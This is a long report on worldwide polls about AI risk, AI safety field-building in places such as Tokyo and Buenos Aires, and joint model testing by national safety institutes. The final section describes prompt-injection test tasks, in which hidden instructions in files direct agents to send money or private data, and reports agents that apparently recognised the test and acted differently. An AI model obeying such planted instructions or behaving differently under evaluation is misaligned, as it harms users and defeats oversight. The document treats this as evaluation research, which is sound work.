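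The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the results for each country. Pew repeated its main question in more countries in 2026 (*Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

Other organisations asked about different feelings. The market research company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor, and PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports its latest Japanese results. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues studied trust for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* describes a survey of emotions by Microsoft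 and the polling company Gallup.

Only one of the polls in the table clearly took place after the break-ins of summer 2026. The British firm Public First ran it for Politico in mid-September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported the results.

| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
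| Pew 2025, from Poushter and colleagues | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, January to April 2025, plus separate American surveys | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | More concerned: Italy 50%, Australia 49%, Brazil 48%, Greece 47%, Canada 45%, Britain 39%, France 35%, Kenya 31%, Germany 29%, Japan 28%, Nigeria 24%, India 19%, South Korea 16% |
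| Pew 2026, from Pew Research Center | 41,113 adults in 35 countries, February to May 2026, plus separate American surveys | The same | More concerned: 40% in the median high-income country, 31% in the median middle-income country |
| Ipsos 2026, from PR Times | 32 countries, published June 2026 | Do AI products and services make you excited? Do they make you nervous? | Japan: 47% excited, 31% nervous |
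| Melbourne and KPMG, from The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Are you willing to trust AI systems? | 46% willing across all countries |
| Gallup 2026, from Punto Informatico | About 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries, published September 2026 | Which emotions do you feel about AI? | Worried, among people who know of AI: Netherlands 67%, Canada 64%, Britain 63%, New Zealand 61%, Ireland 60% |
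| Politico 2026, from Irtafax and Digi24 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries, 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? Should development pause? | At least a moderate risk: 55% to 65%, depending on the country. For a pause: Britain 51%, Germany 45% |

Pew's and Gallup's findings seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports only one country, Israel, where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI. Gallup found that positive emotions about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*).

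Much of the difference comes from curiosity, which Gallup counted as a positive emotion even though people can be curious about something dangerous. It was the most common feeling, at 64% in the median country, compared with 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement. Gallup also let people name several emotions, whereas Pew made them weigh one feeling against another.

Surveys can also give different results within a single country. Pew found 16% of Japanese people mainly excited in 2025, and Ipsos found 47% excited a year later. More than half of the Japanese people in Pew's survey said they were equally concerned and excited, and Ipsos would count many of them as excited, so excitement probably did not triple in a year. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys and similarly finds that many people choose a middle answer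 when the pollster offers one.

Gallup also limited its questions about AI's future impact to people who knew that AI existed. In Malawi that was 12% of adults, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), so the Malawian results cover a small and probably unusual group. Gallup plans to publish results for 140 countries in January 2027, and the same problem will arise in many of them.

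Despite these differences, most of the surveys find more worry in rich Western countries than elsewhere. All seven rich Western countries in Gallup's survey were among its eight most worried. Rich countries are not always more worried, however, and the exceptions are in Asia. In Singapore, 77% of respondents expected AI to help their country, and South Korea had the lowest concern in Pew's 2025 list.

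Many people have not decided whether AI is a good thing. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) discusses a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

Concern has grown in some countries. Between Pew's two surveys, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose by nine percentage points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. Pew finished interviewing outside the United States in May 2026, so the July break-ins can't explain these increases, though Mythos might have influenced some of the later interviews.

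### What "more concerned than excited" leaves out

Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but not what concerns them. Someone who expects to lose a call-centre job, someone tired of deepfakes and someone who fears human extinction can all give the same answer. A person who fears losing control of AI but also hopes for new medicines might choose "equally concerned and excited", which Pew does not count as mainly concerned.

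People can expect a specific harm from AI without saying they are more concerned than excited about it. In Pew's 2026 survey, at least about seven in ten South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, one of the highest shares in the survey. Yet 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, and another 21% were mainly excited. Answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement can likewise fail to reveal a fear of losing control of AI.

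People who had heard more about AI were not more worried about it in Pew's survey. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. But hearing about AI usually means hearing about chatbots and new products. Pew did not ask whether people had heard of a model escaping from a test, so its awareness figures are a poor measure of awareness of AI safety.

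### Asking about catastrophe directly

In Politico's poll, a majority in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% said this would almost certainly happen. Between 22% and 33%, depending on the country, thought the risk was very low or saw none.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought humanity's destruction was almost certain, the highest or nearly the highest share among the six countries. The average for the other five works out to about 11%.

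Respondents to the poll answered in words rather than probabilities, so one person's "moderate" risk might be 2% and another's 40%. The American part of the poll was online. The interviews began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when his warning was widely reported. Without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can say how much of this fear was new or whether it lasted.

Even a question about human extinction does not isolate fear of losing control of AI, because people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans about the two dangers separately in September 2026. It found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but a computer scientist at the university said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Similar pairs of questions in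 other countries would show whether people there fear misuse or AI itself.

The best evidence from outside the West comes from another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and South Africa. Just over a third put AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many people described AI "taking control" in their own words. Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were still the most hopeful about AI's effect on society.

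### Greece and India on the same question

In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of Greeks were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19% of Indians. Some of this 28-point gap comes from differences in who answered the survey and how they answered.

About 26% of Indians gave none of the three answers, compared with 4% of Greeks. Among those who did give one, concern rises to 26% in India and 49% in Greece, and the gap shrinks to 23 points. Some of these Indian answers were probably guesses. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard or read even a little about AI, but 74% gave an opinion on it, so at least 28% gave an opinion without reporting that they had heard of it.

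Translation could account for some of the remaining differences between countries. The English word "concerned" is milder than "afraid", and its translations into Greek and India's languages may be stronger or weaker than the original. Similarly, the Ipsos survey's English question uses "nervous", but an English version of the Japanese release uses "anxious", which sounds more serious. Such word choices alone could produce a difference of a few points between two countries.

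People in different countries also differ in how often they choose the middle of a scale or avoid giving an interviewer a negative answer. A preference for the middle can't explain the gap between Greece and India, because 39% of people in both countries said they were "equally concerned and excited". Politeness is more likely to have contributed, since Pew interviewed Indians face to face and Greeks by phone. A preference for the middle may matter more in South Korea, where 61% chose that answer.

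Neither sample was limited to internet users. Such a limit could make a country look less worried than it is. In Greece, for example, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. A survey that reached only the constant users would put Greece almost level with India. Real online panels are less extreme, but in poorer countries they still miss many people who are rarely or never online, which is a reason to trust Pew's figures for those countries more than figures from online surveys.

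It is unclear whether trust in government affects how much people worry about AI. Pew found that 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. People who expect the state to control a danger have less reason to worry about it, so trust may reduce concern. But a habit of giving favourable answers would also raise reported trust and lower reported concern, so the two could be linked even if trust has no effect on concern.

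Greeks are probably more concerned than Indians, because none of these effects seems large enough to reverse the order. Some of the real difference may be due to age, since India has a much younger population and only 18% of Greeks under 35 were mainly concerned, about the same as the Indian average.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers in different regions disagreed widely in 2016 about how soon machines would surpass human workers, even though they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, an American research project, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents from Asia saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within about 30 years, while those from North America put it at about 74 years.

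The gap became well known, but it is easy to misread. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had been undergraduates, so a Chinese graduate working in California counted as Asian. The question was also about when such machines would arrive, and the answers don't show how worried researchers were, since someone who expects the machines soon may welcome them.

The wording of the question affected forecasts in the same survey even more than region did. The combined forecast was about 45 years when the question was about machines doing every task, but about 122 years when it was about machines taking over every occupation.

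AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at about 5%. These figures combine all countries, so they don't show whether the regional gap has closed.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts included more direct questions about safety, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may seek the same things, such as more resources or protection from being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. The sample is too small to compare countries, but it shows that even experts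 may form opinions with little knowledge of the arguments. These results can't be compared with the Politico poll to show that the public is more frightened than researchers, because the public chose from worded answers while researchers gave percentages.

### Does public worry predict what governments do?

Public concern about AI, as Pew measures it, predicts very little about a country's AI policy. South Koreans were the least concerned of the 25 publics surveyed in 2025, yet their country has since brought into force safety duties for developers of the largest models. Canadians were nearly three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned, but their government let its AI bill lapse and has not replaced it. Britain, near the middle of the list, has the best-equipped AI safety institute but no AI law. Italy and Germany are 21 points apart on Pew's question, but the same EU AI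 Act applies in both.

Answers to the question about AI destroying humanity are no better a guide to which countries signed the September call for international oversight, though the question covered only six countries. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany, whose chancellor signed the call less than a week after the poll. Nearly two-thirds of French people saw at least a moderate risk, but France was not among the first signatories. The signatories also asked for less than the pause that about half of the public wanted.

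Public demand for regulation is also too common to explain which governments act. The Melbourne and KPMG study found that 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. If most people want rules whether or not their country has them, the difference must have another cause, such as a strong safety institute or the wish to attract investment.

Governments may also shape public opinion more than they follow it. Husan Chahal, a researcher on AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. People who hear this for years may come to believe it.

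Public opinion could still give leaders room to act. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A middle power that wants stricter rules than Washington's can therefore expect its citizens to trust it more than they trust Washington, at least outside countries like Greece.

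## How do AI safety research communities form outside the main centres?

A government that wants to act on its voters' worries about AI needs people who can test a model or judge a developer's claims. Japan's AI safety institute has blamed its small size partly on a shortage of such specialists. The two main centres of AI safety research are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but people in many other places have started groups, usually as volunteers with very little money.

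### Counting papers and people

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American project that tracks research, counts AI safety papers by country. The first three columns of figures below come from ETO's *AI safety* and cover English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. The last column shows Stanford HAI's count of "responsible AI" papers at six conferences in 2025. A dash means the country was not among the ten listed.

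| Country | Safety papers | Share of all safety papers | Share of the most-cited tenth | Responsible AI papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 394 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 812 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 68 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 103 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | – |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 54 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% | 84 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | – | – |
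| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 2% | 29 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | 3% | 112 |
| South Korea | – | – | 2% | 57 |

The counts for the eight countries from Germany to Japan add up to about 13,200 safety papers, or 23% of the total, slightly more than the American share. The true figure is lower because a paper with one German and one British author counts once for each country, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Subtracting the American and Chinese shares from 100% doesn't give the share for all other countries either, because some papers don't list where their authors work.

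ETO's definition of a safety paper is very broad. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO staff trained a machine-learning model to pick out anything close to AI safety or security, and that the model makes mistakes. The German total includes 93 papers from Robert Bosch, an engineering company best known for car parts, so some of that total probably concerns the reliability of machines more than loss of control. Trends are also hard to read. American authors had 30% of the papers from 2018 to 2023 in an earlier edition, but 21% in the newer count. The newer count includes five of the same six years, so most of the apparent fall must come from changes in the data.

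India's output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, but its papers average 13 citations, compared with 51 for Australia's. Some of the difference is because new papers have had less time to collect citations. Singapore publishes too few papers to make the main list but ranks seventh for highly cited ones, mainly because of Nanyang Technological University, which also hosts the country's safety institute.

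Stanford HAI used a keyword search and included papers on privacy, fairness and transparency. China and the United States together account for at most 79% of the 1,521 papers it found for 2025. The United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, but China led in 2025. Such a large reversal in one year is a reason not to rely on either year alone.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a much narrower definition, counting fairness and reliability separately. An AI model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 by their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers more conferences, found 1,282 for 2025. The narrower count has no breakdown by country, but Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, ranks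 second among the organisations that led the papers.

Critics in poorer countries often contrast AI safety with research on present harms such as bias, but that research is hardly more international. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that 48.7% of the AI bias papers in its sample had first authors in the United States, and the rest were spread across 51 other countries.

Counting people is harder than counting papers. The field probably had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, but these are rough estimates and nobody seems to have broken them down reliably by country. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS Research, which runs a large training programme for safety researchers, tried to list every organisation in the field with its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) explains that this was difficult because some people hold positions at several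 organisations, contractors appear on no staff list, many groups work on AI only part of the time, and some organisations are just a website that someone built over a weekend.

### From a reading group to a first job

Most new safety papers come from researchers with no visible link to specialised safety organisations. These organisations and their funders were involved in five of the nine conference papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers in the narrower count that could be checked for 2026. A country can therefore gain safety researchers when its existing computer scientists move into safety. Where few of them do, someone has to recruit newcomers, a deliberate effort called field-building.

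These communities often start with a reading group. Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023 with his own money, believing he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on the subject. In its first year the group held 47 weekly sessions, with an average of seven people at each. Of the 52 people who came, 31 returned. Attendees included staff from Google and Rakuten and academics from the University of Tokyo.

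Rogers did not claim all the credit for Japan's growing interest. In March 2023 the Japanese company Araya and the British start-up Conjecture held a conference for about 50 people, including researchers from OpenAI and from RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute (*Japan AI Alignment Conference*). The conference led to the creation of ALIGN, a Japanese funding organisation.

A course takes people further than a discussion. Local organisers rarely have to write their own, since BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, supplies reading lists as well as small grants. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has published on supervising advanced models, started in 2024 and has taught more than 80 people, according to its *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*. One of its courses lasts 13 weeks. Participants meet for two and a half hours every Friday, read for about as long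 at home, and finish with a small project under a mentor.

Some groups also run hackathons, in which teams have a weekend to produce a short research report. In 2026 the non-profit Apart Research held one at 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, and Apart paid most of it. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 14 of the 16 people who answered a follow-up survey were trying to move into AI safety. About half the participants did not answer, and the responses do not show how many will find jobs in the field.

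The next step is a fellowship, which gives a beginner time, money and a supervisor. The Buenos Aires group, BAISH, has a six-month programme called AISAR. It took six scholars in the second half of 2025 and then expanded to 15, with money from the American foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). BAISH has also helped 20 members get into fellowships and training programmes elsewhere.

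Far fewer people get a paid job in the field. Many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. Even so, programmes worldwide expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people working full-time in the field a year earlier. BAISH says at least five of its members work full-time on safety, for employers such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in London.

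Few local communities have set up a permanent institution that would let AI safety researchers stay. BAISH has a sister organisation at the University of Buenos Aires that studies alignment, governance and ways to evaluate AI systems. But *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, found no university laboratory with permanent academic posts and computing power for technical safety work. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

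### National and regional groups

Some European groups began at the national level rather than in one city. AI Safety Bulgaria started in 2024 with volunteers who taught online courses for the whole country, and only later began to build a community in Sofia. France's CeSIA grew out of a national student organisation. In the Netherlands, organisers planned a national body, AIS Netherlands, and advertised in 2025 for someone to found and direct it.

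The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) helped with the Dutch search. Researchers and organisers founded the network in 2023 because groups in different countries had little contact with one another. ENAIS now coordinates an introductory course that local volunteers teach in many cities at once, and it has added an advanced course on AI policy. In one recent round, it could not afford to pay the discussion leaders. Organisers in Latin America copied the idea with a network, LANAIS, which keeps a directory of experts and works in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Its online launch drew 64 people, according to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*.

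In Asia, regional groups have got close to governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists contributors from AI Safety Asia and the Singapore AI Safety Hub alongside staff of the Japanese, South Korean and British institutes, India's IT ministry and the Shanghai AI Lab. This is good evidence that both groups have access to officials and leading scientists, but it doesn't show how many researchers they have trained, which the figures from Tokyo and Buenos Aires are meant to measure.

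### What does one new researcher cost?

BAISH publishes enough figures for a rough calculation. It lists four grants:

- $27,000 from grantmaking.ai
- $15,000 from BlueDot Impact
- $12,500 from Coefficient Giving
- $6,000 from Kairos, which supports student groups

These add up to $60,500, or about $760 for each of the 80 course participants and $12,100 for each of the five members who found full-time work. If all five took a course, about 6% of participants ended up with a full-time job in the field.

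This assumes that none of the five would have entered the field without BAISH, which is unlikely. The group's directors are among them, and someone keen enough to start a safety group might well have found a safety job anyway. The cost of each *additional* person is

total cost ÷ (people who entered × share who would not have entered otherwise).

The total also understates the real cost, because it leaves out the work of the 16 volunteers who run the group. BAISH hopes to pay full-time staff $3,000 a month, so if the volunteers together did one full-time job for a year, their work would be worth another $36,000.

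| How many of the five would have entered anyway | Additional people | Cost of each, grants only | Cost of each, with a year of unpaid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $12,100 | $19,300 |
| Two | 3 | $20,200 | $32,200 |
| Four | 1 | $60,500 | $96,500 |

The estimate changes fivefold depending on a guess about what five people would otherwise have done, and BAISH has no comparison group to replace that guess. The funding total is also uncertain. The largest grant equals the amount BAISH was seeking for its next six months, so it may pay for future work. Without it, the grants come to only $33,500. But the total leaves out the AISAR fellowship, whose cost BAISH does not give. Some people who took a course in 2025 may also find work in 2028, which would lower the cost per person.

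The Tokyo figures have a different problem, which is that the cost per person depends on who counts as having changed careers. Rogers valued his first year's work at $60,000, roughly what American funders pay a full-time organiser of a university group, and said that at least four professionals had changed direction because of it. That is $15,000 per person. But one of the four was still considering a move into research and another was still looking for a job. Counting only the two who had begun work in the field doubles the cost to $30,000 each. One potential donor would have preferred a valuation of $5,000, which would make the cost $1,250 each for the same four people.

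The cost per person doesn't measure what the new researchers go on to do. Some people who enter through safety courses later take jobs that make AI more capable, and a funder worried about loss of control could reasonably count them as a negative result.

### What holds these groups back

Language limits who can take part. BAISH asks applicants for its course to have good English. This is sensible, since nearly all the research is in English, but it excludes able people whom a Spanish course could reach. In Tokyo, one of Rogers's members ran a separate study group in Japanese. ETO's count also omits research that appears only in other languages, so it doesn't fully show the effect of the language barrier.

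A shortage of experienced people does more damage, because beginners can't train one another for long. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that too few senior researchers were available to supervise newcomers. As a result, organisations hire very selectively. AI tools have made this worse by doing some of the work that once justified hiring junior staff. If the established centres lack supervisors, a new group in Bogotá or Sofia will find them even harder to attract.

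This problem takes an unusual form in Tokyo, where most members of AI Safety Tokyo are mid-career professionals. ENAIS considers such people especially valuable to the field because they attract others with similar experience. However, they have salaries and families to consider, and AI Safety Tokyo reports that many want to work on safety but can't find a suitable post in Japan. The group has appealed for professors willing to supervise doctoral students and for companies willing to hire.

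Funding comes from very few sources. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 of the conference papers in the narrower count, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. The Brazilian survey estimates that Open Philanthropy has given about $800,000 to safety work in Latin America. Open Philanthropy has never funded AI Safety Tokyo, although its website mentioned the group as the kind of work it would like to support. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* reports that volunteers ran most of the roughly 80 safety events held there in a year and, because they lacked time, had to turn down good opportunities.

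Governments could make the field less dependent on one foundation, but so far they have funded research projects rather than the groups that recruit researchers. The average grant from Britain's Alignment Project is about £450,000, while BAISH wants $45,000 to employ two and a half people for six months.

Many of these groups also have close ties to effective altruism, which provided conferences, offices and donors before anyone else would. BAISH helped send 16 Argentines to an effective altruism conference in London in May 2026. Rogers used the movement's jargon to describe his four career-changers.

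The risk became obvious in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Projects in poorer countries lost money and staff, and some professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. Some European organisers now want the AI safety community to separate from effective altruism, partly because effective altruism conferences don't suit engineers who care only about AI. However, separate conferences and offices would cost more, and the money would probably still come from the same donors.

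### Stay, coordinate or leave?

Successful groups tend to lose their best people. Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, though AI Safety Tokyo continued without him. The technical safety conference he helped start drew 169 people in Tokyo in April 2025 (*Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*). In 2026 it took place in Oxford, which had the funding that Tokyo lacked. Graduates of programmes at Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

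People who favour sending talent abroad would consider most of this a success. Researchers learn faster beside experienced colleagues and may influence a frontier model from inside the company that builds it, which nobody can do from Buenos Aires. The most talented people might also leave regardless of what local organisers do, in which case a local group at least helps them find safety work abroad.

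The Brazilian survey describes two alternatives. One is for a region to build its own models and computing power, as Chile's national AI centre did when it coordinated LatamGPT, an open model trained on Latin American text. The survey found no systematic safety tests of that model, so owning a model does not by itself create safety expertise. The other, which the survey favours, is to adapt foreign methods to local problems, as the Brazilian team behind MiJaBench did when it tested models' safeguards in Portuguese.

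Some people favour regional coordination because they think single cities are too small. *Scaling AI safety in Europe* proposes that local groups grow into national organisations and then form an international network, perhaps at first under the name of one of them. A reader who replied doubted that a network named after one country would win much support elsewhere. A network can share courses and contacts cheaply, but it can't supervise a doctoral student. ENAIS's trouble paying its course leaders also suggests that a network needs secure funding as much as its members do.

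Whether researchers should move abroad depends on their work. Those who want to study the inner workings of frontier models probably have to move, or at least work for a foreign organisation, while those who want to test models in Yoruba or advise the Japanese government are usually better off staying. AI Safety Tokyo's members have attended events with Japan's safety institute and met officials there, which would have been harder from London. The new institutes in India and Germany will also need to hire people who know both AI safety and the country.

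Experienced members of the field often recommend two kinds of work to people who stay outside the main centres: technical governance and national policy. Technical governance covers the engineering questions that rules depend on. For example, some groups are designing mechanisms for AI chips that would let a company prove how it uses its computing power without revealing its secrets. Researchers can do much of this work anywhere, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, offered a 2026 technical governance fellowship that people could do remotely. Countries with chip industries, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, have engineers well suited to technical governance.

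Brazil can't regulate an American laboratory, which makes national policy look less promising, but supporters argue that a smaller country could be the first to endorse a treaty against superintelligence. Or it could allow everyday uses of AI and ban frontier development, which would give up little if it has no frontier developers. They also cite a conference wargame in which the American and Chinese teams spent most of their time sabotaging each other, then both signed a treaty that the European team had proposed. The players risked nothing by signing, so the game shows only that such an outcome is conceivable.

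Newcomers can also do harm in policy work. A minister who meets an unprepared campaigner may not agree to meet a better one, and many other groups compete for the minister's time. Experienced organisers in poorer countries therefore advise beginners to teach a small course first and approach politicians only once they have results and the trust of people who know the field. BAISH, which has run courses since 2024, now plans a think tank to advise Argentine politicians. Its $45,000 funding request includes a salary for the think tank's leader.

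## How do countries arrive at a shared account of the risks?

Ministers in different countries can each consult a capable local expert and still hear different accounts of the same AI model. Governments have tried to avoid this by having their AI safety institutes test models together, which shows whether testers in different countries reach the same result. Governments also draw on panels of scientists who review the existing research and write down what it supports.

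### Ten members with unequal powers

The institutes cooperate through the Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of testing.

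Testing is also possible for all the members, whereas their legal powers differ widely. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest of the "first wave" of institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three are technical government bodies that do research, help to write standards and work with other countries, but they have very little power to regulate. Being part of a government gives them some leverage over companies that refuse to cooperate, but they still need good relations with companies to see their models.

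Araujo and his colleagues left the EU's AI Office out of the first wave of AI safety institutes because it enforces a law across the whole EU market. The office differs from the institutes largely because of how each began. Britain and the United States set up their institutes within weeks of the Bletchley summit to study a new danger, and Japan followed three months later. The EU set up its office alongside an act that legislators had been negotiating since 2021.

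### Testing agents in nine languages

The Network's second joint exercise, published in June 2025, compared how safely chatbots answered in different languages. The third, on AI agents, came out a month later to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the third exercise. Nine members took part in it, all except the United States.

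One group, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The testers used three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction.
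- The user makes a harmless request that is vague or carries a hidden risk, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent should ask first, or leave the password out.

Most of the tasks came from public collections, though Kenya wrote ten about fraud. The testers translated 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents used simulated software tools, so they could not do real damage. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and then people who knew each language judged it too. The testers did not name any of the four models.

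| Model | Role | Result, depending on the language |
|---|---|---|
| A, larger and closed | Agent | Passed 33% to 57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B, smaller and open-weight | Agent | Passed 14% to 35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C, large and closed | Judge | Disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| D, smaller and open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with the human judges on 23% to 41% of tasks |

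Not every failure involved dangerous behaviour, so these pass rates are less alarming than they look next to the chatbot exercise, where the best results reached about 99%. An agent also failed if it could not get its tools to work on a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

The results also give mixed support to the belief that safeguards work best in English. Model A did better in English than in other languages overall, but Model B did not, and the pattern varied by type of risk.

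### Where the testers disagreed

The human judges sometimes disagreed on what counted as harm. They debated whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some judges marked nearly every case as a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to call a case impossible to assess.

The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human judges. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human judges failed it because it had started, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. But in Mandarin Chinese, both AI judges were stricter than the human judges. AI and human judges disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute in Nairobi that used AI judges to save money would therefore probably get less reliable results than one in Paris.

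Some agents seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity, as the task demanded, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven such cases in English. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that more openness from developers can't solve this problem, because even full access to a model and its training records doesn't stop it from behaving differently under test.

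A second group examined how much a model's score on hacking tasks depends on the tester's choices. Britain, Australia and the EU gave two openly available models 40 difficult tasks and 79 easier ones. They varied the instructions, the tools, the randomness of the models' answers and the amount of text each model could process. The choice of tasks mattered most. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the text allowance barely helped. More randomness made one model perform worse.

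This second group gave each model ten attempts at every task. On the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and the other model did so on 49%. Because a single attempt can be misleading, and the fraud and leakage scores came from single runs, small differences in those scores between languages mean little.

### From San Diego to Seoul

In San Diego the members agreed on some principles, which UK AISI lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The main findings should make sense to a reader without technical training.

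In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, intended for independent evaluators. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, keeping records and "capability elicitation", which means finding out the most a model can do. Without shared guidance, two institutes can report different abilities for the same model because one tried harder to draw them out.

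UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that three members also published on questions left over from San Diego. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. Canada argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. France advised institutes with little money to start with light tests and to ask which decision the result would inform. These are the views of single institutes, and the members still have to agree on how to test agents.

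The San Diego meeting also left open whether every test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. This question matters more for a shared account of the risks, because without such a theory two governments can agree that a model solved 30 of 40 hacking tasks and disagree about whether that is dangerous. The Seoul guide covers how to measure, but it does not supply the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in the same city two years earlier.

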